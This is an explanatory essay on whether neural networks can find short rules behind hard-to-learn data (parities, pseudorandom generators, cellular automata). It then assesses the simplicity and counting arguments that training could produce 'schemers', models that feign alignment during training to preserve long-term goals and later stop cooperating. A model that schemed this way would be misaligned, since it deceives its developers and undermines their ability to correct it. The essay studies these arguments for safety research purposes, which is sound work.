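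Their theorem depends on the source's advice complexity, ℓ, which is the number of bits of help that a sampler with unlimited time needs to generate an example. The help may depend on the sampler's coin flips. If a completely random function labels random n-bit inputs, the sampler can generate an input itself and needs only the label as help, so ℓ is 1, although describing the whole function takes about 2^n bits.

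Given a length s and examples from a source with advice complexity at most ℓ, the problem is to tell these cases apart:

- Some program of length s runs in linear time and is correct with probability at least 1 − ε.
- Every program of length up to σs is correct with probability at most ½ + γ/2.

The number σ is the approximation factor, and ε and γ both approach zero as ℓ grows. "Hard on average" here means hard on average for at least one efficient sampler of such problems. Hirahara and Nanashima prove two equivalences, each for all sufficiently large ℓ:

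- For some choice of ε and γ and some factor σ = ℓ^(1−o(1)), which means ℓ raised to a power that approaches 1, the problem is hard on average exactly if some problem in NP is.
- There is a constant C such that for every choice of ε and γ, the problem with factor σ = Cℓ is hard on average exactly if one-way functions exist (again, hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths).

In the first version, from April 2026, Hirahara and Nanashima stated the smaller factor as ℓ divided by a power of log ℓ, but they weakened the claim slightly in the revision. Removing the small gap between the two factors would rule out Pessiland, the possible world with hard problems but no cryptography.

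The second equivalence matters more for the search claim. If one-way functions exist, it is computationally infeasible to estimate the shortest program's length, even roughly, for some sources that are easy to generate. Finding the program is at least as hard as estimating its length, because anyone who had the program could measure it and test it on new examples. The same assumption makes prediction hard on average for some sources, so at this level of approximation the two difficulties occur together.

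The two theorems rule out a general argument that training must find the shortest program because that program has the best possible score. They don't rule out finding it for a particular data set, and training on modular addition may have come close. Anyone who expects this for a particular task needs a reason based on the task or the path training takes, such as a series of simpler programs that each improve the score.

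## What do trained networks learn when the short rule is out of reach?

When training can't find the short rule behind some data, the network usually learns the parts of the data that it can predict and treats the rest as random. Theorems about pseudorandom data and experiments on parities and random number generators both suggest this. The experiments also show that modest additions to the training data can make a hidden rule learnable.

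### The best efficient model of pseudorandom data

Suppose a network trains on many million-bit strings, each produced by a pseudorandom generator from a new random 128-bit seed. An observer with unlimited time could identify the seed of a new string from about the first 150 bits and predict the rest. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow proves in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026) that the best efficient model gives nearly the same probability to every string.

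Fortnow describes a trained model as a probability distribution μ over strings of n bits. An efficient program must be able to compute μ's probabilities, as a language model does when it predicts the next word. The program may contain a large store of fixed information, which represents the network's weights. μ must also give every string at least some minimum probability. Networks meet this condition because the formula for their output probabilities never gives exactly zero.

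Let D be the distribution of the generator's outputs and U the uniform distribution. The divergence KL(D‖μ) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode a string from D with a code designed for μ instead of one designed for D. Language models are trained to make this number small. KL(D‖U) equals the length of the string minus the length of the seed, which is 999,872 bits in this example, so a model could in principle improve on U by that much. By Fortnow's theorem, if μ fits D at least as well as U does, then KL(U‖μ) is negligible, so μ is itself almost uniform.

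The proof uses the function f(x) = log₂(1/μ(x)) − n, which is how many more bits the string x takes in μ's code than in the uniform code:

1. Over the generator's outputs, the average of f is zero or less, because μ fits them at least as well as U does.
2. Over truly random strings, the average of f is exactly KL(U‖μ), which is never negative.
3. An efficient program can compute f. If the two averages differed noticeably, f would give an efficient test that tells the generator's outputs from random strings, and no such test exists.
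4. Both averages must therefore be close to zero, which makes μ almost uniform.

So an efficient model that saved even one bit per string on average would break the generator. The theorem applies to strings from new seeds, so a network could still memorise a string it saw many times.

It also describes the best efficient model, which training may not find. Fortnow gives an example where an efficient learner can't find it. The data are pairs (y, x) in which y is the encryption of x under one fixed key. A model with the key in its weights could compute x from y perfectly, but a learner that found this model from examples would have broken the cipher. Any efficient learner can therefore only find a model that treats x as random.

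### Structure and apparent randomness

Most data are neither perfectly predictable nor uniformly random. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to separate the two parts for an observer with limited computing time. They use a two-part code (first a model, then the data encoded with its help), much as Shaw and colleagues did for labels. For random data X and a time limit T, let P* be the program that minimises

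|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and E is the average over X. The program must be able to compute probabilities and generate samples within the time limit. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, S_T(X), which measures the structure that the observer can use. The other term, for the same program, is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures what still looks random.

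Their Theorem 9 applies these definitions to a generator G that stretches a k-bit seed to n bits. If no efficient test has an advantage above ε, then for an observer with polynomial time,

n − 2 − nε < H(G) ≤ n + c and S(G) ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. With a secure generator, nε is negligible. A million-bit output therefore has almost a million bits of apparent randomness and practically no learnable structure, although its true entropy is only the 128 bits of the seed.

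The same reasoning applies to rules that are partly learnable. Suppose each label records whether a number is even, except that a pseudorandom function with a secret key picks out one number in ten and reverses its label. A program of a few hundred bits gets every label right. An efficient learner can't tell which labels are reversed, so its best accuracy on new numbers is 90 per cent, which it gets by ignoring the exceptions. To anyone without the key, the data look like a simple rule with some labelling errors.

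Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on cellular automata. The automata they used are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits can specify any of them. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from a random starting row. The models quickly learned to do this for rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and improved slowly on rule 54 as computing power increased. Since all three rules have eight-bit descriptions, description length can't explain the difference.

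Models can learn a few steps of rule 30. In a smaller test, with 32 cells and four steps, the researchers hid h bits of the starting row. The models eventually predicted the result as well as the missing information allowed, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h. One would expect this growth if the models were trying all 2^h possible values of the hidden bits.

On Rule 54, networks that predicted the final row directly seem to have learned a growing catalogue of moving patterns and the results of their collisions. Networks that could work out the intermediate rows one at a time did worse when they had little computing power, but beyond a threshold they suddenly did better, and the measured length of the best model dropped. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had found the brute-force solution of applying the rule repeatedly. A learner with too little computing power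 can therefore end up with a longer description than the rule that generated the data. The researchers expect such sudden simplifications to be uncommon in natural data.

### Sparse parities

Parities are a cleaner test, because theorists know roughly how much computation gradient methods need to learn them. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on sparse parities, in which k of the n input bits determine the label. With 50 inputs and three relevant bits, there are 19,600 possible rules, so a few dozen examples are enough to identify the right one. But with a little noise, gradient descent needs n^(Ω(k)) steps, meaning at least n raised to a power proportional to k.

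The networks came close to this limit. Barak and colleagues tried 15 network designs on tasks with 10, 20 or 30 inputs (n), of which two, three or four were relevant (k). With a suitable learning rate, every design solved every task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as n^(αk), where α is a small constant that depends on the design. Doubling the number of inputs multiplies n^k by 4 if two bits matter and by 16 if four do. The growth became steeper as the number of inputs increased, so these results may not hold for much larger problems.

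Most of the networks performed at chance for a long time and then suddenly learned the rule. For one simplified design, Barak and colleagues proved that the error stays at 49 per cent or more for almost all of the time before the network succeeds. Anyone who stopped training during that period would have seen no sign that the labels followed a rule.

However, the networks weren't searching at random. A random search sometimes finds the solution early, but no network did in a million runs. The gradient was slightly stronger for the relevant bits, and their influence built up long before it affected the error.

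This signal fades as more bits become relevant. Kim and Suzuki (2024) explain in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess with all but one of the relevant bits right scores no better than a completely wrong guess. The gradient is almost the same whichever parity is the target, and small errors in the gradient hide the difference. If the number of relevant bits grows in proportion to the number of input bits, methods that use a polynomial number of slightly inaccurate gradients do little better than guessing.

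This result assumes that an adversary picks the errors in the gradients. It also doesn't cover methods that compare individual examples, such as the linear algebra that solves noiseless parities quickly. Kim and Suzuki note that gradient training can solve parity in polynomial time if the setup allows such comparisons.

### Adding the intermediate steps

The same parities become easy to learn if the training data include the intermediate steps. Suppose that 64 of 128 input bits matter, so there are about 2 × 10^37 possible sets of relevant bits. Kim and Suzuki split the calculation into a tree. The lowest level gives the parity of each pair of relevant bits, the next level combines those results in pairs, and so on up to the final answer. Each of the 63 steps combines only two earlier values, chosen from at most about 18,000 possible pairs.

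They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single gradient update if training scores every step and supplies the correct earlier steps. A model that has to generate the earlier steps itself still learns efficiently if it has extra data for checking them. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) also reports that worked steps reduce the number of examples transformers need. For the parity of all the input bits, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee with the steps than without them.

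Real training data would contain worked steps for only some examples. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studied this case with the parity of 50 bits. Some training examples gave only the answer, while others first gave the parity of the first bit, the first two bits, the first three and so on. When a quarter of the examples included the steps, a transformer still did no better than chance after more than 12 million examples.

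But the network had learned the parity from the long examples. When its answers were sampled at random, a quarter included the steps and were correct, and the rest gave only an answer, which was a guess. The network treated the answers in the short examples as random, although they followed the same rule as the long ones.

It scored at chance level because the standard test always takes the most probable next symbol. A long answer starts by repeating the first input bit, while a short answer is equally likely to be either symbol. If a share p of the examples are long, the first input bit is therefore the most probable first symbol. After writing it, the model continues with probability 2p/(1 + p). This is above one half only if p is more than a third. At p = ¼ the probability is 40 per cent, so the model stops and gives the first bit as its answer. In the experiments, success also began when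 p was about a third.

Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and accuracy rose to 100 per cent after relatively few further examples. Long answers were always right and short ones were right only half the time, so the rewards made long answers more common. In the simplest version, which retrains the model on its own correct answers, each round doubles the odds of a long answer. Even if only one answer in a thousand were long at first, nine rounds would be enough to pass the threshold. This works only if the original data contain some worked examples and the model has already learned from them. Reinforcement learning sometimes failed when the researchers started it too early.

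### Random number generators

Most software that needs random numbers uses a generator that is fast but not designed to resist attack. A linear congruential generator, one of the simplest kinds, computes each number from the last:

x_(t+1) = (a·x_t + c) mod m.

With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, a sequence that starts at 1 continues 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14. The numbers alternate between odd and even, and their remainders after division by 4 repeat in the order 1, 0, 3, 2, even though the sequence looks irregular. For a well-chosen generator whose modulus m is a power of 2, the last binary digit repeats every two numbers, the second-to-last every four, and so on.

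Transformers can find this pattern. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained them on many sequences and tested them on values of a and c that were not in the training data. To predict the next number, a network looked back by the largest power of two that the sequence allowed and copied the low digits that had to repeat. It then used other earlier numbers to work out the high digits. Its accuracy rose in steps, at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on.

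In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) moved on to permuted congruential generators, which scramble the digits of each number and output only some of them. The table shows the results of both studies.

| Generator | Largest modulus learned | Numbers the network needs to see first |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, same modulus in training and testing | 2^32 | Grows as about m^(1/4) |
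| Linear, new modulus in testing | 2^16 | Grows as about m^(1/4) to m^(1/3) |
| Permuted, same modulus in training and testing | 2^22 | About ½√m |

NumPy, a widely used library for scientific computing, defaults to a permuted generator with a 128-bit state. If the last row's formula held at that size, a network would need to see about nine billion billion numbers before it could predict the next one. Yet Tao and Barkeshli cite a specialised attack that recovers this generator's state from 64 outputs, in at most 20,000 hours of processor time, if the attacker knows the multiplier. So other efficient methods can find a rule that is far out of reach for ordinary training.

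Easier examples helped here too. With a modulus of 2^20, a network trained from random weights got stuck and was right only 4 per cent of the time after 75,000 steps. Networks that started from weights trained on a smaller modulus learned much faster and reached far higher accuracy. Mixing in a small share of sequences from a smaller modulus also helped. In one test, it helped even though the network never learned to predict those sequences.

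The evidence on other generators is weaker. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) describes training a network on shortened outputs of the Mersenne Twister, another common generator. But its main measure of success was accuracy on the training data, which could be high whether the network learned the generator or memorised its output.

*Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026), a survey, reports that neural networks have had partial success against weakened ciphers but find no usable signal in properly implemented AES. They do find one when software uses AES in a mode that encrypts identical blocks identically, because the repetitions remain visible. These results are about learning from encrypted examples. An AI system that studies a cipher's design may still discover an attack, as Claude did for versions of AES with fewer rounds.

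### Hashes, keys and chaos in ordinary data

Rules of this kind are common in ordinary data. Finzi and colleagues give the example of configuration files full of hashes and randomly generated access keys. Software often produces such keys with a cryptographic generator, so a short program and a secret seed may have generated thousands of them. A model can learn where a key belongs, how long it is and which characters it may contain, but it can only assign equal probability to every key that fits.

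Hashes are different because they usually have no secret. A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint, and anyone with the file can compute it in a fraction of a second. Inferring a good hash function from pairs of files and fingerprints seems hopeless, but a model can memorise fingerprints that appear often, such as the empty file's. It can also learn the algorithm from a textbook and run it as code. Fortnow points out that language models similarly write programs to multiply large numbers.

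Chaotic systems, such as the weather, are also hard to predict, because small errors grow exponentially even if the equations are short and easy to learn. If an error doubles every day, an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the quantity itself in about 20 days. A model can't predict the exact state that far ahead, but it can learn how often the system visits each kind of state, much as we can know a region's climate without knowing next month's weather. Finzi and colleagues show that this long-run distribution is learnable structure for the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos.

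They also estimated how much learnable structure there is in web text, chess games and small images. It was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three, with the most in text and the least in images.

### What does the loss look like near an unlearnable rule?

The training error at each setting of the weights can be pictured as the height of a point in a landscape. The researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel has conjectured that this landscape becomes extremely rugged around weights that encode a pseudorandom function. Gradient training would then get stuck in dips or wander for longer than any polynomial amount of time. If the function is secure, gradient training must fail, because every efficient method does, but nobody has proved that it fails in this way.

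Work on parity suggests a somewhat different picture. Kim and Suzuki's argument implies that most of the landscape is so flat that it gives almost no indication of which way to go. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues likewise traced the difficulty of parity to a plateau, not to traps, in tree tensor networks, the simplified networks of *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. The landscape may still be steep close to a solution. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* cites a proof by Hahn and Rofin that transformers face a very steep landscape when they learn parity. A landscape can be flat almost everywhere and have a narrow hole at the solution, like a golf course. A good cipher's landscape would probably also be flat away from the solution, because a key with 127 of its 128 bits right predicts no better than a random key. This doesn't rule out the ruggedness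 that Gietelink Oldenziel expects close to the solution.

### A bias towards rules within reach

The example of even numbers with hidden exceptions shows how far this kind of learning can depart from the universal prior. The full rule encodes a million labels in a few hundred bits, with no errors. The rule that ignores the exceptions is slightly shorter, but encoding the labels with it takes about 469,000 bits because it gets one in ten wrong. Solomonoff's predictor would soon put almost all its weight on the full rule. A trained network would learn the rule without the exceptions. It might also memorise some exceptions from the training data, but this would make its description longer without improving its predictions.

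The network still has a bias towards simplicity, since it finds the even numbers and doesn't learn complicated rules for the rest. But it favours rules that improve its predictions a little at a time. This preference doesn't help it learn a rule that is useless until every part is in place, however short that rule is. Rule 54 shows that a network that can't learn the exact rule may still learn a long list of approximate patterns, because these can also improve predictions gradually.

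Whether a network can learn a rule also depends on the rest of its training. The parity of 50 bits looked like noise in the short examples but was easy to learn from the long ones. Starting with a smaller modulus helped networks learn a larger one, and reinforcement learning turned a rare but successful method into the usual one. A proof that a rule can't be learned from questions and answers alone is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can learn it when it also trains on explanations, easier versions of the task and rewards for its own attempts. The same applies to goals if training can teach parts of a goal separately.

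## How does the simplicity argument for schemers work?

The simplicity argument for schemers compares only the goals of two networks and assumes that their knowledge and way of planning are the same. Evan Hubinger set out the argument in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, and Carlsmith examined it the following year.

### Three reasons to behave well

Hubinger assumes training so varied that a model can score well only if it fully understands what its developers want. For example, if a gold coin always lies at the right edge of the screen, a model can succeed by going right, but this stops working once the developers move the coin around. Several kinds of model could still score well, for different reasons. They behave alike in training, so only an inductive bias can favour one over another.

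The talk uses an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, and studies it to find out. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but follows the Bible to stay out of hell.

| Kind of model | Analogy | What its goal has to specify |
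|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Christ | The developers' whole objective |
| Corrigibly aligned | Luther | A reliable way to identify that objective |
| Deceptively aligned (a schemer) | Pascal | Any goal that extends far into the future |

Hubinger then divides a model into three parts and adds up their description lengths:

complexity of the model = complexity of its world model + complexity of its planning procedure + complexity of its goal.

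Every successful model has to understand the world and plan well, so he treats the world model and the planning procedure as the same in each case and compares only the goals. An internally aligned model needs the developers' objective written out in full. A corrigibly aligned model needs only a way to identify that objective, which takes less to specify but can also be complicated. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but not if a person raised it, so a rule that always picks out the mother has to be more complicated. A schemer needs only a goal like "gold coins, for ever". As the developers' objective becomes more complicated, the aligned goals get longer and the schemer's doesn't, so eventually the schemer's is the shortest.

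A listener objected that a schemer also has to represent the training process and what it rewards. Hubinger replied that this takes extra computation but doesn't make the schemer's description longer. Each time it acts, the schemer can use its world model to work out what training rewards, so its weights don't have to store the answer as a goal.

The comparison also assumes that training reaches much the same result whatever route it takes, which Hubinger calls low path dependence. He leaned slightly towards this view in 2022. For the case where the route does matter, he argued separately that turning an existing goal, such as collecting coins, into a long-term one is a small change that greatly improves performance. In both cases he thought schemers were the more likely outcome, but he didn't know by how much. Developers might easily overcome an advantage of ten bits, but one of 10,000 bits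 might require a fundamentally different way of training.

### Two senses of simplicity

Carlsmith distinguishes two senses of "simple." Re-writing simplicity measures how short the network's algorithm would be if rewritten in a language such as Python. This is close to Kolmogorov complexity and is the sense Hubinger uses. Parameter simplicity measures how few parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm.

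Carlsmith argues that spare parameters can be used to earn reward elsewhere, which directly supports only parameter simplicity. The argument extends to simplicity measured by the length of a Python program only to the extent that algorithms with shorter programs also need fewer parameters. Rewriting a network as a Python program also assumes that the network implements some more abstract algorithm. If it doesn't, the program may be little more than a copy of the network.

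Like Sterkenburg, Carlsmith warns against calling something simple merely because it is probable. Calling schemers simple in this sense only means calling them likely, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

Even a real bias towards simplicity may not extend to goals. One explanation for the bias is that the world contains simple patterns, so simple beliefs tend to be accurate. But unless some form of moral realism is true, a model has no true goal to discover, so a simple goal is no more accurate than a complicated one. Carlsmith compares a model that favoured simple goals anyway to a person who believes there are no moral facts but still prefers a simple morality.

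### How much does a simpler goal save?

Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept such as honesty from scratch. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them for concepts this complex, and that it represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes about a million parameters on average. If the simplest schemer's goal took a single parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal would save 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model.

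Even this is far too generous, because a schemer also has to understand honesty if its developers reward honesty. All the candidate models already have the relevant concepts, so only the extra complexity of turning one of them into a goal counts. In Hubinger's picture, the goal contains a pointer to a concept in the world model, which amounts to "go for that".

It isn't obvious why pointing at a complicated concept should take more resources than pointing at a simple one. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese aesthetic of imperfection and impermanence. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but someone who understands both might need no more brainpower to pursue one than the other. A defender could imagine a numbered database that lists simple concepts first, though nobody has shown that networks store concepts this way. If pleasure were number 15 and *wabi-sabi* number 125,355,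 their addresses would have 4 and 17 binary digits.

The version Carlsmith considers best relies only on the claim that some concepts may be easier than others to turn into goals, for whatever reason, and makes no claim about how complex the concepts are. Suppose the developers' goal is number 12,634 in the database and reward is number 35,364. Pointers to them need 14 and 16 binary digits, respectively. If any of the first hundred concepts would motivate scheming, a schemer's pointer needs at most 7.

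To see how large such a saving could be, Carlsmith imagines a model with 2^50 concepts, or about a million billion. A different 50-bit pointer for each concept would be enough to tell them apart, so an efficient system needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If the simplest non-scheming goal has a pointer of average length, and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. If all the pointers were equally long, the schemer would save nothing.

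Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on why training favours simplicity. If the reason is that spare parameters can be used to earn reward elsewhere, 50 of them are negligible. But under the universal prior, a 50-bit advantage would make the schemer's goal about a million billion times as probable. Even the 7-bit advantage it has over the developers' goal in the database example would make it 128 times as probable. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore a good answer to the argument from spare parameters, but not to the claim that training closely resembles ideal induction.

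Both calculations assume that a model stores its goal in a separate place, and that scheming adds no complexity elsewhere. Carlsmith doubts the second assumption, because a schemer has to reason about why reward is useful and when to stop cooperating. If that reasoning needed even a hundred parameters of its own, it would cancel the largest saving in the estimate.

The developers' goal may also be simple, such as "get gold coins in this episode" rather than "act in accordance with human values". Hubinger himself thinks that models trained only to predict text are less likely to scheme, partly because prediction is such a simple goal, but Carlsmith doesn't see why predicting the next word should be much simpler than getting reward.

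### Why not maximise hydrogen?

If training selected strongly for simple goals, it should produce some strange ones. Suppose that "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a model with a detailed understanding of the world. Carlsmith points out that the argument seems to predict a model that schemes to maximise hydrogen, even if its training involved gold coins and had nothing to do with hydrogen. He finds this hard to believe. People who worry about schemers usually imagine goals that came from training, such as a desire for gold over all of time. Human goals are also somewhat recognisably related to the reproductive success that evolution selected for.

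A defender can reply that whatever mattered during training becomes easier for the model to pursue, which would explain why hydrogen loses to gold. But the developers' goal and reward itself also matter a lot during training, so they should become easier to pursue too. A schemer's goal might still be simpler, but its advantage would be smaller.

Strong selection for simplicity also weakens a schemer's reason to scheme. In the usual account, a model behaves well so that training won't change its goal. If training keeps simplifying goals anyway, good behaviour won't protect a goal that could be simpler. Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that the model might still cooperate, because it might turn out to have the goal that training favours most. Carlsmith answers that a model has no reason to expect this if it can see that its goal isn't the simplest.

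The hydrogen objection is strongest against the claim that training always finds the simplest goal. It doesn't apply if simplicity only breaks ties between goals that already developed in training. But in that case, how training produced those candidate goals mostly explains which goal the model ends up with.

### The counting argument

According to the counting argument for schemers, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. So among models that score well there are, in some sense, more schemers, and other things equal we should expect training to produce one. This argument makes no claim about which goals are simple. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think that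 training avoids them.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with a parody that reaches a false conclusion, that we should expect networks to memorise their training data rather than generalise. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises can do anything on new inputs, so there are more ways to memorise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and the number of functions that fit the 992 training problems has over 430 million digits. Almost none of those functions add correctly on the other problems, yet the network generalised.

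Ordinary training avoids networks that generalise badly, even though such networks exist close to the ones it produces. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. The resulting networks often had parameters close to those of a normally trained network, but were right less than 53 per cent of the time on new examples, compared with 98.5 per cent for the normal one.

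Belrose and Pope object to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we count only two, that an event happens or that it doesn't, every event gets a probability of one half. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

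In the discussion under the essay, Carlsmith defended some use of counting possibilities when we know little else. If all we know is that Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, it would be odd to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food. Learning that he once played golf in a city full of cinemas wouldn't change this much. Carlsmith agreed that evidence about what training favours could easily outweigh the count. The parody shows that a raw count of functions is a bad guide to what training produces, but that alone doesn't make scheming improbable. A probability as low as 0.1 per cent needs evidence that training disfavours schemers in particular.

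### Are simpler goals really simpler?

Belrose and Pope offer some evidence of this kind. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it can get away with misbehaving. Carlsmith replied that a schemer pursues the same goal before and after its behaviour changes. So whether scheming counts as a sudden change depends on whether the bias applies to behaviour or to goals, and the known bias applies to outputs.

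They also parody the simplicity argument by arguing that training should prefer memorising, because a network that memorises could always give the same answer outside its training data, which is very simple. This parody is less convincing because, as Carlsmith pointed out, a rule that fits all the training data and gives a constant answer everywhere else isn't simple as a whole.

Belrose and Pope's more serious objection is to the idea of a separate goal. They think a model learns many context-dependent habits, and that people may then describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. Even a component that looks like a goal might not act like one. They imagine a hospital system that generates operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would find ones that exploit the classifier's quirks, such as cleaning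 the operating theatre for ever, rather than start blackmailing the management to cancel all surgery.

If this is right, Hubinger's sum has no separate term for the goal, so the comparison can't be made. Carlsmith answered that people have goals that explain what they do. For example, someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. But he accepted that if models have goals only in a much weaker sense, scheming becomes a far stranger hypothesis.

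### Do arguments about programs apply to networks?

In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger objected that the parody about memorising should count programs rather than functions. As in Bushnaq's derivation, a shorter rule leaves more bits free for padding, so more programs contain it. Among 1,000-bit programs, a 100-bit rule for points on a straight line would appear in at least 2^900, while a 500-bit list of the memorised points would appear in only 2^500.

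He then applied the same reasoning to goals. Let a be the length in bits of the simplest aligned goal, l the number of bits needed to say "pursue the following over the long term", and b the number needed to say what to pursue. If a is 40, l is 10 and b is 50, the simplest aligned goal takes 40 bits and the simplest schemer's goal takes 60. But if anything after the first 10 bits gives a usable long-term goal, random bits produce some schemer about once in a thousand attempts, and the aligned goal only about once in a trillion. Random bits can therefore produce schemers more often than the aligned goal even if the simplest schemer's goal is longer, provided that l is smaller than a.

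Belrose replied in the same discussion that this weighting isn't indifferent, because it strongly favours short programs, and that there was no reason to expect reasoning about Turing machines to apply to neural networks. Belrose might accept that the Solomonoff prior could lead to scheming if it described networks, but took this as a reason to reject the prior as a model of deep learning. Elsewhere, Belrose said that researchers were investigating in what sense networks favour simple functions.

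Hubinger agreed that networks don't favour short programs alone, but considered it a reasonable first approximation to assume they do. He said the mathematics was mainly useful for preventing mistakes in counting. Another critic thought the mathematics made the argument harder to assess, because its symbols stood for unproven assumptions, such as a clean division between world model, planner and goal.

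Hubinger seems right about the parody. The experiments on seven-bit functions showed a bias towards simple functions strong enough to prevent much overfitting, so counting functions equally was a mistake. But those experiments measured whole functions, and nobody has measured l or a in a network. The mathematics shows what follows if l is smaller than a, but doesn't establish whether it is.

### Counting running time

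Some people consider speed as well as length when they call a goal the "simplest". One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay argued that training should favour the simplest goal compatible with the training problems. Another replied that every long-term goal is compatible with those problems, because a capable schemer gives the right answers whatever it wants. The first reader then explained that they had assumed a preference for fast programs as well as short ones.

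Schemers need extra computation, because a schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal. Carlsmith treats this need for extra reasoning as the main argument against schemers that depends only on the finished model. He imagines a network that can perform fewer than 10,000 steps in a row and needs at least ten of them to decide to behave well. Those steps take around 0.1 per cent of the computation it could spend on earning reward, a far larger share than 50 parameters out of a trillion. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, he said that the extra reasoning seemed more important than the simpler goals.

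Hubinger accepts that schemers are slower but doubts that this will stop training from producing them. His evidence is that networks just large enough to fit their training data often generalise worst, and that much larger ones do better. He infers that favouring little computation makes models worse, so developers will move away from it. This evidence is hard to interpret because the number of parameters limits how complicated a network's algorithm can be, as well as limiting computation, as Hubinger assumes.

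### Revisions from 2025

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, have changed the estimate of running time. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) argues that a model such as DeepSeek-R1 has so many steps available that a few more would hardly matter. It nevertheless lowers the estimated probability of scheming from about 25 per cent to about 15 per cent for the first AI systems that can speed up alignment research tenfold.

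The main reason is where training starts. DeepSeek-R1 began as a model of mostly human text, in which people rarely work hard at mathematics as part of a secret plan. Reinforcement learning then changed it by no more than a few megabytes of transcripts could convey. By the essay's estimate, the model needed at most a few kilobytes of this information to try hard and use what it already knew. Even one kilobyte is 8,000 bits, far more than Carlsmith's 50-bit pointer. Training could therefore easily supply enough information to pick out a different goal, so the pointer's length is unlikely to prevent scheming.

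Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, restate the older arguments as separate influences on which motives a model ends up with. They compare three kinds of model that could score equally well: schemers, models that seek reward or something close to it, and models with a patchwork of narrower motives. Simplicity favours schemers and reward-seekers over the patchwork, because one general motive covers every situation with fewer parameters. The counting argument favours schemers over reward-seekers, while the speed argument favours reward-seekers. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the selection model leaves out how an AI system's own reflection might change its motives.

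In this version, simplicity no longer favours schemers in particular. Mallen and Shlegeris also note that earlier discussions usually measured the simplicity of a goal alone, not of all the weights involved in pursuing it. When all those weights are included, simplicity can even count against schemers. A schemer needs some way to recognise when to stop pursuing reward. If no such occasion arises in training, a model without this ability is simpler and scores just as well.

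## Does learning hardness weaken the simplicity argument for schemers?

Learning hardness is a serious problem for the simplicity argument only if the argument relies on the universal prior. Other versions are based on spare parameters or on the number of goals that would motivate scheming, and neither requires training to find the shortest program. The hardness theorems are not about goals, so applying them to schemers requires inferences that nobody has proved or tested.

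### The shortest goal and the selected goal

The four-step argument assumes that training resembles ideal induction, which favours the shortest description. That assumption doesn't hold in general. Pseudorandom functions have short descriptions that no efficient learner can find, and even when prediction is easy, finding the shortest rule that fits can be infeasible. So even if a schemer's goal has the shortest description, that alone isn't enough reason to expect training to select it.

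The reply that hard-to-learn functions are artificial answers only part of the objection. Even when the data are learnable, training may settle on a rule far longer than the shortest one, as it did in Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment. A defender of the simplicity argument could still argue that short goals tend to be easy for training to find. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence because the universal prior doesn't provide any.

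A defender could also replace the universal prior with the idea that training behaves roughly like drawing random networks until one fits. Carlsmith notes that if this were exactly right, having to build a model in stages wouldn't affect which model training produces. Stages do seem to matter in evolution, which apparently has difficulty producing wheels, perhaps because it can't design an organism from scratch.

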